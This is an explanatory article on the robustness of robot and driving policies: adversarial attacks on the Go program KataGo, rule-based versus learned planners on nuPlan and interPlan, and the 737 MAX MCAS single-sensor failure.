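### Arms that hold up better

The full LIBERO-Plus test has 10,030 altered tasks. According to *DIVA* (2026), the test's official rules allow a model to train only on the ordinary LIBERO demonstrations, which contain no altered scenes. Fei and colleagues also departed from this rule by training one version of OpenVLA-OFT further on more than 20,000 successful runs in varied conditions, which they generated with the same software that had produced the altered scenes.

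Other groups have since tested new designs under the official rules. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports that a model called ABot-M0 completed 96.75% of the original tasks. *ΔWAM* (2026) presents a model that completed 98.2% of them.

| Model | All altered tasks | Camera moved | Different starting pose |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT, version trained on all tasks | 67.9% | 55.6% | 21.7% |
| The same after training on varied runs | 79.5% | 92.8% | 30.3% |
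| ABot-M0 | 80.0% | 65.7% | 60.8% |
| *ΔWAM* | 87.8% | 60.9% | 96.2% |

In a year, the best model's failure rate on altered tasks fell from about 30% to about 12% without any training on altered scenes. That is still nearly seven times *ΔWAM*'s failure rate on the original tasks. Results also vary widely with the type of change. Training on varied runs almost solved the camera problem but did little for the starting pose, while *ΔWAM* copes better with the starting pose than with the camera. A model in *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) came fourth out of fourteen overall but completed only 9.8% of tasks when the camera moved.

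Changes in geometry may cause trouble partly because of how models express movements. Many use fixed coordinates, such as ten centimetres towards the north wall, so the right numbers for picking up a cup change whenever the arm starts somewhere else. *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026) describes a model that first selects a local frame of reference from its visual input, then expresses movements relative to that frame. It completed 69.7% of tasks with the camera moved and 66.0% with a new starting pose, the two kinds of change on which it improved most. The model has less to learn because the same movement works from many starting positions.

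### Beating a superhuman Go program

Fei and colleagues sampled changes from a range they had chosen, much as changes might arise in ordinary life, and did not try to make the robot arms fail. An opponent looks for the change that does the most harm, and the best-studied example comes from the board game Go.

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, and a player captures a group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it. KataGo was the strongest publicly available Go program in 2022. It had learned by playing against itself, using more than 15,000 days of processing on a high-end graphics chip. Its network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search then looks ahead from the most promising moves. KataGo plays better when it examines more positions before each move, and at 4,096 positions it is much stronger than any human.

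Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an attacker program solely to beat KataGo. The attacker played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The researchers could run that network on any position but didn't use its weights. An untrained attacker would have lost every game against a strong KataGo, so it started against early, weak versions and moved on to stronger ones as it began to win.

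The first attacker beat KataGo in 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game under the scoring rules in use. The attacker needed only 0.13% as much computing as KataGo's training. After Wang and colleagues added a short rule that stopped KataGo from passing until passing was safe, the attacker lost all 1,000 games.

They trained another attacker against the patched program, using 14% as much computing as KataGo. It found a different weakness.

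| Positions KataGo examined per move | Games | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| None (patched) | 1,048 | 100% |
| 4,096 (patched) | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

Searching 10 million positions for one move takes over an hour on a good home computer. The attacking program plays Go badly enough to lose to human amateurs.

*Adversarial policies in Go*, the research team's website, describes an attack that begins when the attacker places a group of stones and KataGo surrounds it, forming a ring with its own stones. The attacker then surrounds the ring and captures it all at once, although KataGo has many chances to save it. For most of the game KataGo estimates its chance of winning at over 99%, and that estimate often collapses only one move before the capture.

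KataGo's developer suggested that the network evaluates whether a group is safe by passing information from stone to stone, a local method that fails when the stones form a loop. Self-play may explain why training never corrected this error. Both players in those games had the same flaw, so neither was likely to build a ring and attack it.

People can use the trick too. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned it from the attacker's games and beat a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server more than 90% of the time. The researcher also won after giving the program a nine-stone head start. Other players have used the trick against several other leading Go programs.

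### Three defences and their new attackers

KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of training games, at first 0.08%, from positions in which the trick was already under way. The original attacker soon stopped winning. But after Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further against the improved program, it won 47% of games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move.

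Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this defence and two others. In the second defence, an attacker found a weakness in KataGo and KataGo then trained against it, for nine rounds. For the third, they built a Go program on a vision transformer instead of KataGo's type of network, in case that type caused the weaknesses. They trained new attackers against each defence.

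| Defended program | New attacker | Positions examined per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | new trick without a ring | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | final attacker of the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds | separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds | separately trained attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
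| Vision transformer | ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The attacker in the first row uses a new trick, getting KataGo to give away two stones and then using a rule against repeating positions to stop it from recapturing them. This attacker used 6% as much computing as KataGo's training. Most of the other attackers still used rings, with changes to the size, the shape or the group inside. Human players see these as small variations on one idea and defend against them the same way, but the defended programs had learned to handle particular rings without learning what the rings had in common.

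The nine rounds of defence made a low-compute attack much less reliable against a program that searches deeply. After them, the program usually beat every earlier attacker. The separately trained attacker won only 4% of games when the program searched 4,096 positions, whereas the original attacker had won 97% against undefended KataGo with the same amount of search. The separately trained attacker's training then stalled. However, the final attacker of the series still won 42% of games against far deeper search, using 26% as much computing as the defended program.

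Both groups of researchers hoped that training against a varied population of opponents would work better than self-play. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports such an experiment in a two-player fighting game. Policies trained against many opponents were generally harder to exploit than one trained alone. Even so, a policy trained to beat them won more than half its games against each of them. Human players could also beat them fairly consistently by defending and kicking low at the right moment.

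### Ordinary shift and a deliberate opponent

Safety engineers usually estimate risk from how often a condition occurs and how much harm it causes. This works when conditions change by chance. If someone knocks a robot's camera out of place once a year, a weakness to camera position matters about once a year. The estimate fails against an opponent, who can decide how often the condition occurs. A position that KataGo misjudges might come up in one ordinary game in a million, but an attacker who knows about it could produce it in nearly every game.

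KataGo shows that these two risks can differ greatly. Enthusiasts and professionals had used it since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, none of them had exploited the ring. Those years of heavy use were good evidence that KataGo was strong against ordinary opponents, but they revealed almost nothing about how it would fare against a determined one.

The two risks also need different tests. For ordinary shift, testers can sample the cameras, poses and lighting that a robot is likely to meet and count its failures. For an opponent, they have to train a new attacker against the finished defence, since beating the old attacker proves little. The policy is at least as weak as the best attack they find, but it could be weaker, and finding no attack doesn't show that none exists.

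Engineers also have different remedies for each. Training on recordings that include recoveries helps against drift, and training with varied cameras helps against a moved camera, because the same conditions recur. But an opponent switches to whatever the last round of training left out. Tseng and colleagues suggest letting a defended program keep learning while it is in use, so that it can adapt as the attacker does. In a machine that can kill, however, the policy on the road would then no longer be the one engineers had tested.

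### Whether more data and larger models will solve this

Many researchers expect these weaknesses to disappear as models grow and train on more examples, and some evidence supports this. The best score on altered LIBERO tasks rose by 18 points in a year. π0.5, which has a larger network and more varied training data than π0, could handle objects moved about twice as far. KataGo lost less often when it searched more.

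The benefit of extra data depends on the kind of data. In the racing game, extra laps by the expert made no difference, while laps that included the learner's own mistakes eliminated the falls. Fei and colleagues' varied runs raised the score by 37 points with a moved camera but by only 9 with a new starting pose. *Rethinking Visual-Language-Action Model Scaling* (2026) found in a systematic study that adding data from different types of robot often made a model worse, because the same command can produce different movements on different arms. *ΔWAM* reached its score without the large-scale training on robot data that several competitors had used, so some of the year's progress came from better methods.

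For long tasks, the amount of data needed can also become impractical. In Simchowitz and colleagues' hardest stable tasks, more recordings reduce the error, but each extra step multiplies the error by at least 1.05. If doubling the recordings halves the error, a task 50 steps longer needs about 11 times as many recordings to keep the same error, and one 100 steps longer needs about 130 times as many. These are worst cases, and real tasks may be much easier. Engineers may be able to avoid the problem with far fewer recordings by changing how the data is collected or letting the policy plan several actions at once.

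Scale has helped less against opponents. The ring still beat KataGo, even though KataGo was already far better than any human and, in Go, unlike in many image tasks, playing well against an attacker doesn't conflict with playing well in general. The outcome depends on how much computing attack takes relative to defence, and so far attackers have needed only a fraction of what the defender used. Tseng and colleagues think that a large enough collection of attacks might eventually produce a fully robust Go program, because defending against any one known attack takes little computing. In their nine rounds, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing as training against them, so they think the most direct way to improve the defence is to find attacks faster.

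## Hand-written rules against learned planners in simulated driving

Unlike Go, driving in simulation can be done surprisingly well with a few hand-written rules. In 2023 a planner made of such rules beat every learned planner in a comparison on a large driving benchmark. It was simple in that a person could read its rules. Learned planners have since caught up on ordinary scenes, but both kinds still fail often in rare ones.

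### Why copying a driver is different from driving

A planner is the software that decides where a driverless car should go over the next few seconds. It receives the positions and speeds of nearby road users, the lane layout and the route. It outputs a path with a time for each point, and a controller turns the path into steering and braking.

An open-loop test gives the planner a recorded scene and measures how far its path lies from the one the human driver took. In a closed-loop test, the planner drives a simulated car, so its actions affect what happens next. nuPlan, a simulator built on 1,300 hours of recorded driving, offers both tests. Each closed-loop scene lasts 15 seconds and is scored from 0 to 100 for progress, comfort, speed and distance from danger. Causing a collision usually reduces the score to zero.

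Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, found that planners with good open-loop scores often drove badly. They trained a small network, PDM-Open, on only the car's own recent motion and the centerline of its lane. It got the best open-loop score of all the planners they tested, despite having no information about other vehicles. Most human driving is just continuing along the lane, so a network can predict it well without traffic data. In closed loop, PDM-Open's small errors compounded, and the car eventually left the road.

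### How the rule-based planner works

Their rule-based planner, PDM-Closed, extends the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a formula for following the car in front that dates from 2000:

- acceleration = a × [1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (s\*/s)²]

Here v is the car's speed, v₀ its target speed, s the gap to the car in front, s\* its target gap, and a its maximum acceleration. The exponent δ sets how sharply acceleration falls near the target speed. If δ is 4, a car at half its target speed on an empty road accelerates at 94% of a. At the same speed, but with a gap of half s\* to a car in front, the last term becomes 4 and the car brakes at about three times a.

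PDM-Closed repeats these steps as it drives:

1. It searches the map for lanes that follow the route and takes the line down their middle.
2. It predicts that all other road users will keep their present speed and direction.
3. It applies the formula with five target speeds, from 20% to 100% of the speed limit, and three positions: on the line, one metre to the left and one metre to the right. This gives 15 candidate paths.
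4. It simulates four seconds of driving along each path.
5. It scores each path for traffic rules, progress and comfort, and chooses the best.
6. If even that path leads to a collision within two seconds, it makes an emergency stop.

Dauner and colleagues tested the planners on Val14, a set of 1,118 scenes. In one version of the test, the other cars repeat their recorded movements whatever the planner's car does, and in the other they react to it using IDM.

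| Planner | Type | Open loop | Closed loop, recorded traffic | Closed loop, reacting traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urban Driver | learned | 82 | 53 | 50 |
| GC-PGP | learned | 83 | 59 | 55 |
| PlanCNN | learned | 64 | 73 | 72 |
| PDM-Open | learned | 86 | 50 | 54 |
| IDM | rules | 38 | 76 | 77 |
| PDM-Closed | rules | 42 | 93 | 92 |
| Replay of the human's path | | 100 | 94 | 80 |

IDM alone drove better than every learned planner. The 2023 nuPlan contest, which 25 teams entered, averaged open-loop and closed-loop scores, so the researchers added a network to PDM-Closed that altered only the path more than two seconds ahead, a part the controller never used. This doubled the open-loop score without changing how the car drove, and the combination won the contest. When the researchers let the network alter the whole path, the closed-loop score in reacting traffic fell from 92 to 58.

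The benchmark suited PDM-Closed in several ways. The planner received exact positions and a detailed map, and it chose paths by a score much like nuPlan's own. The reacting cars also followed IDM, and *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), a paper on the benchmark, points out that this may have given rule-based planners an unfair advantage. That advantage can't explain the result in recorded traffic, where PDM-Closed led the best learned planner by 20 points.

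### Learned planners catch up

By 2026 the gap had closed. Most of the scores below come from *Mosaic* (Le Large, Steiner and colleagues, 2026). CaRL's score comes from *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (Look, 2026).

| Planner | Type | Recorded traffic | Reacting traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | rules | 92.8 | 92.1 |
| Diffusion Planner | learned from recordings | 89.9 | 82.4 |
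| FlowDrive | learned from recordings | 91.2 | 85.4 |
| CaRL | learned by trial and error | 91.3 | 90.6 |
| GIGAFLOW | learned by self-play | not reported | 93.8 |
| FlowDrive\* | FlowDrive plus rules | 94.8 | 93.0 |
| Mosaic | PDM-Closed and FlowDrive\* | 95.6 | 94.2 |

GIGAFLOW outscored PDM-Closed without training on any of nuPlan's recordings. It learned by driving among copies of itself, so it practised recovering from its own mistakes. *ExecDiffuser* (2026) reports that another learned planner averaged 85.6 over six nuPlan tests, against 84.5 for PDM-Closed. Two of the six tests use scenes that researchers picked because PDM-Closed performed poorly in them, so the average favours its rivals.

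Mosaic asks both of its planners for a path and rejects any that would cause a collision within two seconds if other road users kept their speed and direction. It then follows the better remaining path, or brakes hard if none remains. When the simulated traffic reacted to the car, each original planner caused 25 collisions in the 1,118 scenes. With this stricter check and harder braking, PDM-Closed alone caused 17, FlowDrive\* alone 15 and the two together 16. Without the check, the pair caused 40. Adding the second planner raised the score, but the check reduced the collisions. Le Large and colleagues attribute 12 of the pair's 16 collisions with the check to faults in the benchmark, such as scenes that begin with cars about to crash.

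On a real road no planner receives exact positions. Look therefore tested sixteen textbook planners on the imperfect output of UniAD, a network that turns camera images into a planned path. Each planner replaced only UniAD's final planning stage. The tests ran in HUGSIM, which renders realistic camera images from recorded drives and adds extra cars. Nine of the planners scored higher than UniAD's own and seven scored lower. The best, which searched for a route around obstacles and then optimised the steering and speed, scored 41.8 out of 100, against 32.0 for UniAD. It hit a standing car in 13 of 80 scenes, compared with 31 for UniAD. It did no better than UniAD when another car steered at it, because UniAD's forecasts did not anticipate the turn. A newer learned model, WA-JEPA, scored 44.9 on the same scenes, so the result shows that rules can cope with imperfect vision but not that they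 beat the best networks.

### Blocked lanes and crash sites

PDM-Closed could score 92 on nuPlan without ever changing lanes. *Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?* (Hallgarten, Zapata and colleagues, 2024) introduced a harder test, interPlan, which adds obstacles, people and new destinations to nuPlan scenes. It has 80 scenes, ten each of eight types: construction zones, crash sites, jaywalkers, parked vehicles to edge around, parked vehicles to overtake, and lane changes in light, medium and heavy traffic. A car that gets stuck behind an obstacle scores zero.

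PDM-Closed still came first, but with a score of only 42. The last three columns cover the 30 lane-change scenes.

| Planner | Type | interPlan score | No collision | Stayed on the road | Reached the right lane |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | rules | 42 | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| IDM with a lane-change rule | rules | 31 | 80% | 93% | 52% |
| DTPP | learned | 25 | 93% | 60% | 33% |
| PDM-Open | learned | 25 | 43% | 60% | 40% |
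| GameFormer | learned | 11 | 87% | 30% | 30% |
| Urban Driver | learned | 4 | 47% | 30% | 30% |

The hand-written rules mostly failed by stopping the car. PDM-Closed halted at every crash site and never moved again, because its rules don't cover wrecks that stay in place. The learned planners more often hit something or left the road, although DTPP changed lanes in time to pass one crash site. PDM-Closed scored 48 in the scenes with jaywalkers, while plain IDM scored 66. PDM-Closed judged its speed only two seconds ahead, so in two scenes it reacted too late to avoid the pedestrian. In another scene, it swerved past people at high speed when it should have waited.

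In Le Large and colleagues' tests on interPlan two years later, FlowDrive scored 37 and PDM-Closed scored 41. FlowDrive\* scored 44 and handled jaywalkers much better than PDM-Closed, but both scored zero at crash sites. Mosaic, which could switch between those two at every step, scored 30 at crash sites and 54 overall.

*GRID-Planner* (2026) reports a score of 57 for a learned planner, which would put that planner ahead of all of these. But *GRID-Planner* and *G2DP* (2026) both give Diffusion Planner 53, whereas Le Large and colleagues and *ExecDiffuser* give it 25. Scores differ so much between papers that only comparisons within one paper mean much.

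*RAD-LAD* (2026) presents a rule-based planner that replans its route and does significantly better than PDM-Closed in rare scenes. It argues that tests on these scenes partly measure the limits of PDM-Closed's fixed route. PDM-Closed's failures therefore don't show that rules in general cannot handle rare scenes.

### Changing the scene, season, weather, light and traffic

Planners on nuPlan don't process camera images, but Mallak and Maalouf (2026), in *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number*, tested networks that turn images directly into steering and throttle. They trained most of the networks on rural summer drives in dry daylight among other cars. In closed-loop tests, they then changed the scene, season, weather, time of day or type of traffic, alone and in combination. A run counted as a success if the car drove for just under seven seconds without an event that ended the run.

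Moving from country to city cut success by about 31% on average, and so did moving from day to night. Replacing cars with animals cut it by 10%, and rain by 7%. Moving to the city and to night together cut it by 29%, slightly less than either change alone, perhaps because street lighting makes edges easier to see. But going from spring to summer and from day to night together cut it by 81%. As with the robot arms, testing each change separately would have been a poor guide to their combined effect.

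Success depended heavily on the type of network. A conventional image network fell from 100% success to 41% after one change and 39% after three. A vision transformer, a newer design, fell to 63% after one change and 49% after three. Policies that used image features from large networks trained on internet pictures still succeeded 85% to 90% of the time after three changes. The best of these took 2.4 seconds per decision, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 33 metres. Another took about 0.04 seconds and had an 85% success rate.

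Training in harder conditions also helped. With the same small number of recordings, a transformer trained in winter snow succeeded in 98% of runs after one change, compared with 65% for one trained in summer. But a 98% success rate over seven seconds is still very far from safe driving.

### Removing a pedestrian from the picture

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Leaderboard*, tested whether driving policies react to pedestrians. They gave each of six publicly released policies real camera images from Singapore, then the same images with a pedestrian erased. If a policy planned the same path both times, the pedestrian had no effect on its plan. A separate detection program found the pedestrian in all the original images and in 8.5% of the edited ones.

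How policies ranked on standard benchmarks barely predicted how they ranked at keeping clear of pedestrians. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.09 for one benchmark and 0.43 for another, and with only six policies, neither differs reliably from zero. AutoVLA came first on the 783 Singapore scenes in one benchmark but fifth on the 246 with a pedestrian close to the car's path.

The study's most striking figure is that only 1.9% of responses were genuine avoidance. Yang and colleagues calculated it as follows:

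1. They ran all six policies on the 246 scenes at three starting speeds: the recorded speed, 4 metres per second and 8 metres per second. This gave 4,428 cases.
2. They kept the 787 cases in which the path planned without the pedestrian would have passed within a metre of where the pedestrian actually went, after allowing for the size of both.
3. They counted a case as avoidance if restoring the pedestrian shifted the path by at least half a metre on average over 2.5 seconds, and also increased the average distance from the pedestrian by at least half a metre.
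4. At the recorded speed, the shift also had to be larger than the one caused by darkening the image to look like night.

Fifteen cases passed. The required shift is small, because steady braking at 0.5 metres per second squared is enough to produce it. But a good response can fail the distance requirement. A car that stops two metres short of someone may be closer to them on average than one that drives through the same spot and ends up ten metres beyond it. Uncounted stops of this kind probably don't explain most of the result, because the median change in the length of the planned path was at most 8 centimetres for every policy.

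The test was open-loop, so a policy that would have braked half a second later got no credit, and the results don't mean that these policies would hit 98% of pedestrians. But a policy can have a low collision rate that has little to do with responding to pedestrians. DiffusionDrive rarely reached a pedestrian because it planned to travel only half as far as a human driver. At 8 metres per second, its plans hit 7.6% of visible pedestrians and 9.2% of those erased from its view. SimLingo, which was trained in a simulator, planned to travel more than twice as far as a human and hit 40.5% of visible pedestrians and 36.6% of erased ones.

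Darkening the image moved every policy's path at least twice as far as erasing the pedestrian did. DiffusionDrive planned to drive 37% faster when given the darkened image.

### Training against hostile traffic

Dangerous scenes are rare in recorded driving, so some researchers generate them. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) describes a method called ADV-0, in which a driving policy and an attacker take turns training. The attacker generates several possible paths for another vehicle, and the program estimates how badly each would disrupt the policy. The policy trains mostly against the most disruptive paths. The attacker then learns to generate more paths like these, with a penalty for paths that differ too much from how people drive.

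Across six trial-and-error learning methods, training with ADV-0 cut the policies' average crash rate from 21% to 16% in ordinary test scenes. In scenes with an attacker, the rate fell from 31–37% to 22–29%, even though three of the four attack methods were absent from training. The crash rates of two planners that had learned from recordings fell by similar proportions, PlanTF's from 36% to 26% and SMART's from 40% to 31%.

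This training made ordinary driving safer too, unlike Lechner and colleagues' training against tiny changes in pixels. A likely reason is that the attacks were movements a real driver might make, so what the policies learned was useful in other situations. In rare scenes selected from real recordings, with reacting traffic, the share with a near miss fell from 90% to 63%, which is still very high.

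### When short rules are robust and when they are only untested

Engineers can calculate the range over which a short rule will be robust before any test. Mosaic checks two seconds ahead and brakes at 8 metres per second squared, so if the car detects a stationary obstacle two seconds away and brakes at once, it can stop in time at any speed up to 115 km/h. On a wet road that halves the braking, the limit is 58 km/h. Engineers could restrict the operating domain to stay within these limits. Nobody could have predicted from inspecting DiffusionDrive's network that it would speed up in the dark.

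Reading the rules can also reveal what they leave out. PDM-Closed moves at most one metre from the middle of its lane, so it cannot change lanes. Its forecasts will be wrong whenever another driver turns or brakes.

A rule-based planner may avoid collisions only because it never attempts the difficult part of a task. PDM-Closed had no collisions in 30 lane-change scenes, but it never changed lanes. When Hallgarten and colleagues gave IDM a lane-change rule, it had collisions in a fifth of those scenes, some of them because the rule relied on cars behind to brake and they didn't. Thirty scenes is also a small sample. A planner that crashed in one lane change out of ten would still have about a 4% chance of completing all 30 without a crash. Even the 1,118 ordinary nuPlan scenes amount to less than five hours of driving.

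## The Boeing 737 MAX and its single sensor

Hand-written rules can be as brittle as learned policies. The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), the software involved in two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX in October 2018 and March 2019, was a short rule with no learned components. It pushed the nose down when one sensor gave a false reading. The crashes killed 346 people and led to a worldwide grounding of the aircraft that lasted 20 months, according to the flight-tracking service Flightradar24.

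### What MCAS did

The MAX is an updated 737 with larger engines. Boeing's tests showed that the new engines and their housings pushed the nose up when the aircraft flew at a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If that angle becomes too large, the wing stalls and loses much of its lift. US rules do not allow the pitch controls to get lighter as an aircraft approaches a stall. Boeing also wanted the MAX to handle so much like its predecessor that pilots could switch to it without simulator training. KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the Indonesian investigators' final report on the first crash, gives both the rule and Boeing's aim as reasons for adding MCAS.

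MCAS pushed the nose down by tilting the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail. Pilots also tilt the stabilizer, using switches on the control wheel, so that the aircraft holds its attitude without a constant push or pull on the control column. They call this trimming. The column moves the elevators, smaller surfaces on the trailing edge of the stabilizer. If the stabilizer is too far out of position, the elevators cannot make up for it.

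MCAS worked only when the autopilot was off and the flaps were in. Its rule was roughly this:

1. If the angle of attack exceeds a limit that depends on speed, tilt the stabilizer to push the nose down.
2. When the angle has fallen far enough, tilt the stabilizer back.
3. If a pilot uses the trim switches, stop. If the angle still reads high five seconds later, go back to step 1.

In the original design, one activation of MCAS could tilt the stabilizer by at most 0.6 degrees. In March 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds, where flight tests had shown that the stabilizer needed to move further, and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. The stabilizer can tilt only 4.2 degrees in the nose-down direction, so two uncorrected activations were enough to move it to its limit. On other 737s, pulling back on the column interrupts any electric nose-down trim, but on the MAX Boeing had to disable this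 older protection for MCAS.

The aircraft had two flight-control computers and two angle-of-attack sensors, small vanes on either side of the nose. Each computer received the angle from the vane on its own side, and only one computer ran MCAS on any given flight. The left computer ran it on the first flight after power-up, and the two alternated on later flights. MCAS therefore used one sensor at a time, the minimum possible, and never compared the two vanes.

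### Lion Air 610

On 28 October 2018 an engineer in Denpasar, Indonesia, replaced the left vane of a Lion Air MAX because of repeated faults in the captain's speed and altitude displays. The replacement read about 21 degrees too high, most likely because a repair shop in Florida had miscalibrated it. The post-installation test should have revealed the error, but KNKT could not establish that the engineer had done it properly, and the photographs the engineer supplied as evidence showed a different aircraft.

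On the next flight, to Jakarta, MCAS activated 12 times before the crew found a way to stop it, which took 3 minutes and 40 seconds. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit had warned that the aircraft was diving. The captain turned off the stabilizer's electric motor with a pair of cutout switches, and the crew flew on, trimming with a hand wheel. The captain logged the warnings about airspeed and altitude, but not the stall warning or the use of the cutout switches. An engineer in Jakarta therefore flushed the air-pressure lines that serve those displays and released the aircraft.

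The plane took off again the next morning as flight 610, with 189 people on board. As the nose lifted, the captain's control column began to shake, which warns of a stall. Messages then appeared that the two pilots' airspeed and altitude readings disagreed, because the computers use the angle of attack to calculate both.

About two minutes later the crew retracted the flaps, and the stabilizer tilted nose-down for 10 seconds. The captain had the flaps extended again, which disabled MCAS, a system the crew had never heard of. When they retracted the flaps again, MCAS activated more than 20 times in six minutes, according to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019). The NTSB, the US accident investigation board, took part in the investigations of both crashes.

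The captain trimmed the nose back up each time, while the first officer searched for the unreliable-airspeed checklist and air traffic control gave the aircraft eight heading changes. The captain then handed over the controls without mentioning the repeated trimming. The stabilizer was at 5.4 on the cockpit's trim scale, where 0 is fully nose-down. The table shows the next activations, from KNKT's data.

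| Seconds from the first activation | MCAS trimmed nose-down for | Reading afterwards | First officer trimmed nose-up for | Pull on the column |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 s | 3.4 | 1 s | not given |
| 15 | 3 s | 2.9 | 5 s, in two presses | 29 kg |
| 27 | 8 s | 1.3 | 2 s | 37 kg |
| 43 | 4 s | 0.3 | 2 s | 42 kg |

US rules allow a design to require a pilot to pull with a force of at most 34 kg, and only briefly. By the end, the aircraft was descending at more than 10,000 feet a minute. The recording stopped 54 seconds after the first activation in the table, and nobody survived.

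The crash resulted from repeated activations. The first officer only partly corrected the errors they caused, and the remaining errors built up, much as they do when a cloned driving policy drifts out of its lane.

### Ethiopian 302

On 7 November 2018 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, told MAX pilots to respond to a false angle-of-attack reading by using the cutout switches and leaving them off for the rest of the flight. Boeing began work on new software, but the aircraft kept flying with the old version.

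On 10 March 2019 Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 took off from Addis Ababa with 157 people on board. The NTSB describes the flight from preliminary data:

1. Shortly after take-off, the left vane's reading rose to 74.5 degrees, 59.2 degrees higher than the right vane's. The captain's column began to shake, the speed and altitude displays disagreed, and a general warning came on.
2. The crew retracted the flaps, and MCAS trimmed the nose down for nine seconds. The captain corrected only part of this.
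3. Five seconds after the captain stopped trimming, MCAS activated again. The captain fully corrected the second activation, but what remained of the first still held the nose down.
4. The crew discussed the cutout switches and apparently used them. This stopped MCAS, but it also disabled the electric motor that they needed for trimming, and they had to keep pulling on the column to stay level.
5. About 32 seconds before impact, the recorder registered two very short nose-up trims, so the switches were probably back on. MCAS activated five seconds later, and the aircraft pitched into its final dive.

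This crew did use the remedy in the FAA's directive, but too late. The cutout switches left the stabilizer wherever MCAS had put it, so they worked well only if the pilots trimmed the aircraft first.

### Why the rules allowed one sensor

Aircraft designers rate each possible failure by how bad its effects would be, and the rating determines how often the failure may happen. These are the limits KNKT applies:

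| Class | Effect | May happen at most once in |
|---|---|---|
| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins or significantly more work for the crew | 100,000 flight hours |
| Hazardous | Much smaller safety margins, or so much work that the crew may make mistakes | 10 million flight hours |
| Catastrophic | The aircraft cannot continue to fly and land safely | 1 billion flight hours |

Regulators call the limit for catastrophic failures "extremely improbable". No test can directly confirm that an aircraft meets it. The world's 737s flew about 240 million hours in 17 years, so at that rate the fleet would need about 70 years to fly a billion hours. Because estimates can be wrong, regulators also require that no single failure can cause a catastrophe, however unlikely engineers think that failure is. Designers usually meet both requirements with redundancy, which lets them use parts whose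 failure rates are high enough to measure.

Boeing rated an unintended MCAS activation as "major", so the rule against single failures causing catastrophes did not apply. Boeing also did not have to trace the effects of each component's failure in detail, an analysis that KNKT thinks could have exposed the dependence on one vane. KNKT concluded that a second sensor was optional because of the rating, not because of any technical obstacle.

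The rating depended on assumptions about pilots that Boeing took from FAA guidance. Boeing assumed that pilots would notice the movement and react within three seconds. It also assumed that they could hold the nose up with the column alone, would soon trim away the force, and would use the cutout procedure if the stabilizer kept moving.

Boeing checked these assumptions in a flight simulator by moving the stabilizer as MCAS would. It did not simulate a faulty vane, so the test pilots did not face a shaking control column or warnings about speed and altitude. The simulation therefore did not show how bad the combination would be, just as tests that changed one condition at a time did not show this for a robot arm. Boeing's engineers and test pilots discussed repeated activations but judged them no worse than one, because they expected pilots to correct each activation fully before the next.

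KNKT's report is inconsistent about whether anyone tried the full 2.5-degree movement in the simulator. KNKT writes in one passage that pilots tried it at low speed and rated it minor, but states in its findings that no simulator test let the stabilizer move that far.

Real crews reacted quickly, but differently than Boeing had assumed. The captain of flight 610 pulled back on the column within two seconds of the first activation and did not use the trim switches until the activation ended, eight seconds later.

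Boeing had in effect counted the pilots as the backup for the sensor. But one faulty vane both triggered MCAS and set off the alarms that made it harder for the pilots to recognise the problem. A faulty vane was therefore a common-cause failure for the system and its human backup.

KNKT also estimated how often vanes fail. At the time of the Lion Air crash, the MAX fleet had flown about 500,000 hours with two vanes per aircraft, so one failure in that time is a rate of one per million vane hours. That rate is acceptable for a major failure, ten times too high for a hazardous one and a thousand times too high for a catastrophic one. An estimate from a single failure is very rough, but there is better evidence from 737s in general, which had 25 false or unexplained stall warnings in those 240 million hours, mostly because of vane failures. That is about one in 10 million hours, still a hundred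 times too high for a failure that could be catastrophic.

### The warning that did not appear

The MAX's display software could already compare the vanes. Boeing had intended every aircraft to show the message "AOA DISAGREE" whenever the two angles differed by at least 10 degrees for 10 seconds. Because of a software mistake, the message worked only on aircraft with an optional angle-of-attack display. About 20% of airlines had chosen that display, but Lion Air had not.

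Boeing discovered the mistake in 2017, decided it did not affect safety, and planned to correct it in 2020. The message only informed the pilots and would not have stopped MCAS. But KNKT thinks the crew of the flight to Jakarta would probably have reported it. The maintenance procedure for that message includes checking the angles from the vanes.

Boeing also left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals, with the FAA's agreement. The company argued that MCAS worked automatically in the background and that existing procedures covered its failures. When Boeing raised the limit from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees, it briefed the FAA's flight-test staff and updated one technical description, but not the stabilizer's safety assessment. KNKT concluded that the FAA's flight-control specialists may not have known about the change.

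### Comparing two sensors and voting among three

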